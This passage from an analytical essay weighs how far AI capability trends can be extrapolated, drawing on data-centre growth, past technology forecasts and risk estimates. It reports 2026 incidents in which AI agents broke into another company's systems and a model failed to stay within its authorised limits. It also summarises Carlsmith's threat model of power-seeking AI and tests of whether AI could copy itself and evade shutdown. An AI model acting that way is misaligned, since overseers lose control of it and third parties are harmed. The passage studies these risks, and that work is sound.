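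The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, roughly the average electricity use of the United States. OpenAI forecasts somewhat slower growth, to at least 10 gigawatts in 2027.

Local opposition and late suppliers are already slowing some data-centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the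 capacity to produce it, so weak demand is not the problem.

**Data.** Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that developers would be training on all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. It is unclear how much this matters, because reinforcement learning doesn't need ordinary text and AI can help write new problems for it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a dispute over whether better algorithms let models learn more from the same data, or whether much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some data improvements, such as filtering bad text out of a training set, help only once. Few figures on what companies spend on data are public, so nobody can extrapolate this input properly.

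Estimates of algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a tenfold gain in efficiency each year. Some kinds of improvement have obvious ceilings. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed. No comparable ceiling is known for algorithms as a whole.

But developers have achieved these gains by increasing research effort, which includes staff and the computing power used for experiments. In a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. Staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. A company with 5,000 employees that kept tripling its staff every year would have to employ everyone on Earth within about 13 years. If growth in human staff and computing power slows, algorithmic progress should slow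 too, unless AI does more of the research.

### When AI research could speed itself up

AI already does a growing share of AI research, and better models could help produce still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. In their model it happens when

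$$\rho \cdot \varepsilon \cdot \kappa > 1.$$

Here $\rho$ is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, $\varepsilon$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and $\kappa$ is the number of points gained when the logarithm of efficiency rises by one. (The published index uses a larger scale than the one in Ho and colleagues' paper.)

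They set $\rho$ at 1 and $\kappa$ at about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make research about three times as productive, so that efficiency triples again at least as fast as before. That requires $\varepsilon$ to exceed about 0.15, or 15% per point.

The current value seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't shown that AI made programmers faster overall. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Even if that were true, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

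Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4- to 2-fold gains, which would make $\varepsilon$ only 2 to 4%. Individual productivity gains also overstate the effect on research, because research needs more than labour.

At 9%, the product in the formula is about 0.56. A loop of that strength adds to the growth that people and chips provide but can't replace it. If those outside inputs stopped growing, each round of improvement would be smaller than the last, and growth would gradually fade. If the product were exactly 1, progress would stay exponential without any increase in outside inputs, and above 1 it would accelerate.

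The September 2026 estimate is quite uncertain. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. $\varepsilon$ is probably also rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The product, which has averaged 0.56 since early 2025, could therefore be higher now. But an August 2025 METR survey found that experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

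Even a loop that passes the threshold could speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Improving that stage can at most halve the total computing power needed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests that research agents may also run out of easy improvements, comparing them to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. The acceleration might also be confined to work that is easy to score, which would not be enough for premise 4.

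### Decisions to stop

None of these calculations accounts for developers choosing to hold back, which they did several times in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

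In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A two-week pause would barely show in a long-run trend. If time horizons double every seven months, losing two weeks of progress makes them less than 5% shorter than they would have been, a difference far smaller than METR's margin of error. A developer that pauses one kind of training can also still improve its algorithms and order more chips.

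Regular pauses would matter much more. If pauses took up a quarter of developers' time, 20 years would contain about 26 doublings instead of 34, and horizons would end up nearly 400 times shorter. The pauses of 2026 are too few to establish such a pattern, but they followed incidents in which capable systems did things their developers hadn't authorised. More capable systems could cause more serious incidents, so the pressure to pause may grow as the trend continues. Competition discourages pauses, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

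### How many years the causes support

The known causes support something like the present growth in computing power until about 2028, and perhaps until 2030, which is two to four years from late 2026. OpenAI expects its spending to grow more slowly from about 2028, and by about 2030 the leading developers could use up most of their room to grow faster than the world's chip supply. Harari's latest dates run to the mid-2040s, about 15 years after that.

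AI could keep improving even if growth slowed after that. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to halt in 2029, since companies could keep adding chips with a constant budget, and both chips and algorithms would keep improving. Progress could also become faster than today's if AI research passes the threshold before the other inputs slow. In the conversation between Sevilla and Edelman, who both extrapolate trends professionally, one says that by 2040 "my forecasting fails".

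A steady pace of AI progress until the 2040s is less likely than either a slowdown or an acceleration. Spending, electricity and staff can't keep growing as they have, so for the pace to stay steady, AI's contribution to research would have to rise by just enough each year to make up the difference. Progress would slow if that contribution rose too little and accelerate if it rose much more, and nothing in the economics of AI would keep it rising at the required rate for 20 years.

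## How earlier long-range technology forecasts turned out

Economic arguments make steady AI progress until the 2040s look unlikely, but people have made similar arguments about trends that then continued for decades. Few people have systematically checked how often this happens, and most of the old forecasts are hard to check.

### Why so few old forecasts can settle anything

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. His employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He concluded that one could learn little from past forecasting exercises.

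Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet qualifies, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Harari's comparison of future AI to a *T. rex* is also too vague to score.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence, but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. There was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with, so a high score might only mean that they had picked easy questions. Even in the best-known exercises, the organisers apparently never went back to check whether the forecasts had come true.

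Muehlhauser did find a few studies that scored large sets of old forecasts, including *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). He thought they all had many of these faults. He paid one study's researchers for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, and found that hard to learn from too.

### Scoring the forecasts of 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale and judged about 45 of the 100 accurate. They gave high ratings to the forecasts about business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and low ratings to those about human hibernation and mining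 with nuclear explosives.

Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, inferred their confidence from a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought each of the first 100 was more than 83% likely, so with only 45% correct they were hugely overconfident.

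Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. He attributes the higher accuracy to steady trends in computing, which continued because falling costs let more people experiment.

In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay argues that anyone in 1966 who had projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one large exception, where the projection would have been too low. Kay bases this on judgement rather than a count. But if he and Albright are both right, extrapolating trends from the 1960s worked well in one field and badly in most of the others.

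A defender of premise 3 could fairly point out that AI belongs to the field where forecasting worked. But the correct forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were mostly about people using more and cheaper equipment, not about how intelligent the equipment would be.

Forecasts from before the computer age did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those years with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists were no more accurate in their own subjects than anyone else. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change.

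Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two clearly affected accuracy, the method used and how far ahead they looked. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, as were those that used quantitative methods such as trend fitting. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest share of events that eventually happened, so expert opinion seems best for judging whether something will happen, while trend fitting seems best for judging when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so adding a few years to each would not correct them.

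This work grew out of a study that Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, prepared for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports the same two main results from it, along with a warning against forecasts that lack dates, measures and testable events. Muehlhauser doubts the random guessing that the team used as a baseline. That makes it hard to say how good the forecasts were overall, but the advantage of short-range forecasts over long-range ones doesn't depend on the baseline.

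### Political forecasts scored after 25 years

The closest thing to a proper test of long-range forecasting comes from politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people for probability forecasts about world politics. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how accurate those forecasts were.

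Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, including 4 and then 11 specialists in nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, such as Pakistan, Iran and Sweden, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored every answer with the Brier rule,

$$(f - x)^2,$$

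where $f$ is the probability given and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

The specialists' error scores on nuclear weapons averaged 0.034, against 0.057 for everyone else. At 10 and 25 years, the specialists easily beat a rule that always predicts no change. They also beat a rule that always forecasts the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists did no better than the others on borders (0.097 against 0.092), and errors there grew about two and a half times as fast as on nuclear weapons as the forecasts looked further ahead.

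So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly. Only 12% of the nuclear candidates changed status in 25 years, and 23% of the borders changed. The researchers acknowledge that they asked easy questions about a calm period, used small samples, and gave the forecasters little time to think. A quantity that doubles every few months is much harder to forecast.

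Their results also show how people misjudge long periods. If an event has a constant chance $f$ of happening in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1 - (1 - f)^T.$$

A 10% chance over five years therefore becomes 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this formula requires. Someone who extrapolates AI progress can make the same mistake by judging a break in the trend unlikely in the next five years and then forgetting that the risk accumulates over longer periods.

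Forecasters can also score well despite misjudging the risk of a rare disaster. The nuclear specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the others did, and they scored better because there was no war. If one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

### Jumps and changes of slope

Technology can suddenly move ahead of its past trend as well as fall behind it. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies and measured each one by how many years of progress it represented at the old rate. For example, if a record stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year, an invention that raises it to 800 today completes 100 years of progress in five years. That puts the record 95 years ahead of the old trend.

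AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twelve of them contain at least one clear jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2020) describes the ten events responsible, which include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Those weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Over the previous thousand years, explosives had improved only from about half of TNT's power to twice it.

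Twelve out of 38 is about a third, but the group picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share among ordinary trends should be lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies and assumes that a third of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be 8% of the technologies. Neither the ratings of chess programs nor AlexNet's result in labelling photographs was more than ten years ahead of its trend.

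For a long forecast, the rate of progress after a jump usually matters more than the jump itself. When physicists found a new class of superconductors (materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough) in the 1980s, the record working temperature began rising by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Over 30 years, the old rate adds 12 degrees and the new one 171. But the new rate didn't last either. At that rate, the record would have risen from about 93 degrees above absolute zero in 1987 to 264 in 2017, when the actual record at normal pressure was still below 140.

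AI Impacts counted only progress that came early, so its figures don't measure how often trends stall. Grace describes one stall, in ship size. The Royal Navy's largest warships grew faster and faster until the late 1860s, on a curve that would have reached infinity at about that time. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures no one built a larger ship for about four decades.

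### Moore's law and the airspeed record

Moore's law is an often-cited example of a trend that continued after critics predicted it would end. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would raise the number from about 60 to 65,000 by 1975. He based this on about six years of data. The forecast was roughly right, and chips were still gaining components more than half a century later.

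But chips didn't keep gaining components at the rate Moore had measured, and in 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. At the original rate, a chip would have had 69 billion components by 1995, more than 10,000 times as many as the 5.5 million in Intel's new Pentium Pro processor. A forecast that progress would stop in 1975 would have been only about 85 times too low. Extrapolating the original trend therefore worked better over two years and over ten, but over 30 years it did worse than assuming progress would end. The best forecast over 30 years was continued growth at a slower rate.

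Neither extending the trend nor expecting it to flatten would have reliably predicted the airspeed record. AI Impacts calculates that the record rose by an average of 16 miles an hour each year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke it, and by 129 a year after that. In 1955 the record was 822 miles an hour. Extending the old trend would have given about 980 for 1965, and expecting it to flatten would have given an even lower figure, but the record reached 2,070. By then the faster trend had lasted ten years, longer than METR's series has so far. Extending it from 1965 gives about 3,400 miles an hour in 1975 and 5,900 in 1995, but the record has stood at 2,193 since an American spy plane set it in 1976. A forecast of slower growth made in 1965 would have been right over any period, though extending the trend for two years gave a figure only about 12% too high.

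Astral Codex Ten explains the curve as several generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limit. The last generation's limit was about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and no government wanted to pay for the next kind of engine. An engineer and an economist could have worked out much of this at the time, but not from the graph alone.

### Solar power and birth rates

Official forecasters have made the opposite mistake, repeatedly predicting that growth would level off. Astral Codex Ten cites a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra in which successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* forecast that solar installations would stay at about the rate at the time, while the real figures kept climbing. The blog attributes these forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but the International Energy Agency publishes them.

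In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, the International Energy Agency expected 244 by 2030, or growth of about 12% a year. The world passed that figure in 2016, after growth of about 40% a year. The agency describes such numbers as scenarios that assume existing policies, not as predictions, which partly excuses the error. Still, extending the trend would have been far more accurate at both two and seven years. It is too early to judge a 30-year forecast.

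In countries where the birth rate was falling steadily, the United Nations kept predicting that the fall was about to slow, and it kept being wrong. Extrapolating the trend was more accurate for the first several years, but it could not have stayed accurate for 30. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, and at that speed it would reach zero in 2034. It rose slightly in 2024. The UN was right that the fall had to slow, but for years it was wrong about when. Anyone who says today that AI's exponential growth must end is in the same position.

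### Moravec's machines

Moravec's 1988 forecast went wrong in a different way, because the trend he relied on continued. He expected supercomputers to perform ten trillion operations a second by about 2010. He estimated that a brain does about as much, so he predicted human-level AI for the same time. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says that such computers arrived in 2008 and calls the computing part of his forecast nearly exact. But Japan's Earth Simulator was already performing about 35 trillion calculations a second in 2002, so his computing forecast was too cautious by most of a decade.

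The computing power Moravec predicted for 2010 arrived, but the AI he expected from it did not. In 2010 no program could reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs. For forecasts of computing power more than ten years ahead, extrapolating the trend was more accurate than expecting it to slow. But someone who wrongly expected computing to stall would have made a better forecast of AI in 2010 than Moravec did. His mistake was to infer intelligence from operations per second. Cotra's Biological Anchors handled that step more carefully. The part that has since proved wrong is her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve, which was too low and made the forecast of AI progress too slow.

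### Recent forecasts of AI

The earlier forecasts most like today's are also the most recent. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

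By contrast, *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. It describes, month by month, how AI might surpass people at AI research within about two years. When the project graded the predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the things it could measure had run at about 65% of the forecast pace. A later grading found a pace closer to 75%. In the scenario, AI programs better than any human in March 2027. If the rest of the scenario slipped in proportion, that would happen between about November 2027 and March 2028.

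For a forecast that many readers thought absurd, that is a good result, and people who expected progress to stall soon after 2022 did much worse. But these forecasts have been tested over one to three years, and so short a test can hardly distinguish between the curves that matter later. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* gave about 40% probability to an ordinary exponential for time horizons and about as much to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, all the later doublings on the second curve together take

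$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months},$$

after which the horizon is infinite, much as the size of warships should have been in the 1860s. After one year the two curves differ by a factor of only 1.2, which is well inside METR's margin of error. After three years they differ by a factor of about 150. A forecaster could therefore get an excellent grade for the first year with a curve that is useless by the fourth.

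### Trends that people remember

The famous cases are a biased sample, because trends that end within a few years rarely become well known or have laws named after them. Suppose 1,000 technologies are improving exponentially and each trend has a 5% chance of ending in any year. About 900 are still going after two years, 600 after ten and 215 after 30. If historians write only about some of those 215, readers will overestimate how reliable such trends are.

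Astral Codex Ten chose the solar and birth-rate forecasts to illustrate the mistake of predicting a plateau too soon. A sceptic could make a similar list of forecasts that were too optimistic, such as flying cars and undersea cities. Muehlhauser complains that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, each side lists the anecdotes that suit it. Farmer and Lafond tested their error formula on 53 technologies, which are a fairer sample, but they could only use technologies whose prices someone had recorded for years.

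### Two, ten and thirty years ahead

Extrapolating the current trend is the sensible default for forecasts two years ahead. It worked well for chips, solar power and birth rates, and even starting from 1965 it was only modestly wrong about airspeed. Anyone who expects AI progress to depart from its trend before late 2028 should be able to name a cause, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to stop training. The grading of *AI 2027* also suggests allowing for the pace to be off by about a third.

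A ten-year forecast is usually more reliable about a trend's direction than about its rate. Chips kept improving after 1975 but doubled half as often, while airspeed records rose eight times as fast after 1955 as before, then hardly at all after 1965. A forecast that extends METR's trend line for AI to 2036 is worth keeping as one possibility, but these cases don't justify treating it as more likely than not. The Lindy rule similarly gives a seven-year-old trend a 41% chance of lasting ten more years.

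None of the forecasts that succeeded at 30 years assumed that a fast growth rate would stay constant. Tetlock's specialists did well on questions where little changed, and Kahn and Wiener's better forecasts predicted that some kind of equipment would be widely used, without specifying how powerful it would be. It is reasonable to expect AI in 2056 to be more capable than today's. But premise 4 requires a forecast of how much more capable, which is the kind of forecast that Moore's original doubling rate got wrong by a factor of 10,000. A sceptic's forecast of the level at which AI will stop improving has no better support, as the solar forecasts show over much shorter periods.

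## From a capability trend to an estimate of risk

Even a perfect forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2056 would not establish premise 5, which says that such systems carry grave risk. To estimate the risk by some date, a forecaster has to multiply two probabilities:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{arrival}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{arrival}).$$

Arrival means that AI with a specified level of ability exists by the date. The second factor is the chance of catastrophe by then, given arrival. A full estimate would also include catastrophes caused by weaker systems. A capability trend is evidence about arrival. METR's line may help predict when systems will complete month-long projects, but it doesn't show what goals those systems would pursue, who would control them, or whether people could shut them down.

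Some invented figures for 2060 illustrate how much each factor can matter:

| | Chance of harm given arrival: 0.5% | Chance of harm given arrival: 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2060: 50% | 0.25% | 25% |
| Arrival by 2060: 95% | 0.475% | 47.5% |

Raising the chance of arrival from 50% to 95% would take far better evidence about trends than anyone has, and it would not quite double the risk. Raising the chance of harm if AI arrives from 0.5% to 50% would multiply the risk by 100. So someone who trusts every capability graph may still estimate a much lower risk than someone who gives arrival even odds, if they think harm is much less likely. The chance of arrival matters more for early dates, when it could be tiny. If one forecaster gives dangerous AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 50%, their risk estimates differ 50-fold even if they agree about everything else.

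The trend also affects the second factor indirectly. If such AI arrives in 2032, people will have had less time to learn how to control it than if it arrives in 2055, and it will have more years in which to do harm before 2060. A more careful calculation therefore adds up the possible years of arrival,

$$R = \sum_t p_t \, h_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the chance of arrival in year $t$ and $h_t$ is the chance that arrival in that year leads to catastrophe by the deadline. A faster trend shifts probability towards early years, in which $h_t$ is probably higher. How much higher depends on safety research and institutions, which a forecaster has to study separately.

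### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to break the risk into parts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that plan ahead and seek power because power would help them to achieve almost any goal. He estimates the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, by which he roughly means an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true:

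| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would do | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
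| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the first step concerns whether these systems arrive, and it requires more than a long time horizon. The other five multiply to 7.9%, so proof in 2021 that the systems would arrive by 2070 would have raised Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to only that figure. Doubling the third step from 40% to 80% would have raised the total to 10%.

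His reasons for the later steps don't depend on growth curves. On the third step, he points out that developers select systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But he expects testing to expose many problems before release, and developers can limit what a system can do. On the fourth, he worries that less careful developers will release risky systems and that their rivals will feel pressure to follow, though smaller accidents should give some warning. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. A disaster of that size is still very far from humans losing control of the world, so he gives this step less than a 50% chance.

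In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Expecting AI to arrive sooner can't explain the whole change, because his old figures multiply to only 7.9% even with arrival set at 100%. He must also have come to think harm more likely, or have allowed much more than his original percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't follow the six steps.

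Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah wrote that he put in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who guesses 60% for each of six steps gets 4.7%.

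The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks this format makes readers underestimate the danger. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that Carlsmith asks how we might avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how we might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Lifland's question can lead to a high estimate of risk even if each step will probably go well. Suppose reaching safety requires six things to go right and each has a 90% chance. The chance that all six do is 53%, which leaves a 47% risk.

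Carlsmith had foreseen part of this problem. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so every extra step tends to lower the total. He also recast the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the six-step version, so this was hardly an independent check. He also worried that his estimate might be too high, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were his friends and colleagues, who were unusually worried about AI.

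### "This century" and "in 2032"

Many people who worry about AI don't name a year, so their claim depends much less on a trend. Suppose, for illustration, that the level that matters is a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 7.4 doublings from the 12 hours METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. At one doubling every seven months, AI would reach it in mid-2030.

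For AI to reach that level in 2032, the average doubling time has to be between about nine and a half and eleven months. A slightly faster or slower pace would move the date to 2031 or 2033. For AI to reach it by the end of 2100, the doubling time only has to be shorter than about ten years. The trend could slow to a seventeenth of its seven-month pace and AI would still get there by then. Almost every objection to long extrapolation, including that errors grow with distance and that spending and electricity are limited, weakens the claim about 2032 far more than the claim about this century.

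The weaker claim could still be wrong. Current methods might stop improving before AI reaches a one-year horizon, and researchers might not find better ones in the next 74 years. AI might pass every long-horizon test and still lack an ability that real power requires, such as winning people's trust. A major war or a lasting international ban could halt development. If the claim is about Harari's *T. rex*, it is too vague for anyone to say whether 74 years is enough.

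The claim about this century is also less useful, because someone who accepts it still doesn't know whether a safety law that takes effect in 2040 would come in time.

### What forecasters have estimated

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, for all causes combined, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

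Different expectations about the arrival of AGI explain only part of that gap. In a later survey, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 0.225%. It rose to 1% when the institute asked them to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would exist by 2070. That is still a third of the estimate the AI experts had given without that assumption.

The institute paid participants for persuasive arguments, yet few people changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format. They had to argue in written comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and had 59 questions to cover. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts also weren't a representative sample. About 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement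 tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it worry about AI.

The institute tried again in 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

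The sceptics and the concerned group gave similar chances, 90% and 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's median risk by its median chance of such AI arriving gives a probability of harm, if it arrives, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, a difference of about 170-fold. This method is rough, but refining it would not close a gap that large.

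The groups disagreed partly about when stronger AI would arrive. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a large fall in population or in human well-being. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the whole period.

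The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the institute expected the answer to remove only about 5% of the disagreement. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Tests of AI systems can't easily refute either starting point.

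The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-range questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress. Their underestimates are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than either group did in 2022, but the results don't show which group is right about what happens after it arrives.

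By 2026 experts and superforecasters nearly agreed on when AGI would arrive. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance, so the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. AI qualifies as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If we replace Carlsmith's 65% with the median expert's 80%, ignoring the different definitions and deadlines, his total rises from 5.1% to 6.3%.

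In 2023, after the tournament, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so either the wording affected the answers or the two samples differed by chance.

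Wording also affects the forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues note that the same survey's median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of human labour. These risk figures also measure slightly different things. Carlsmith counts a permanent loss of human power even if everyone survives, whereas the 2023 collaboration counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

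### Thorstad on growth and power

Many arguments for AI risk assume that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, and objects only to the accelerating growth that is supposed to follow.

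One of Thorstad's examples is a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite in 2026, when it is actually about eight billion. He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad thinks AI researchers, human or artificial, will face the same difficulty because the easy discoveries come first.

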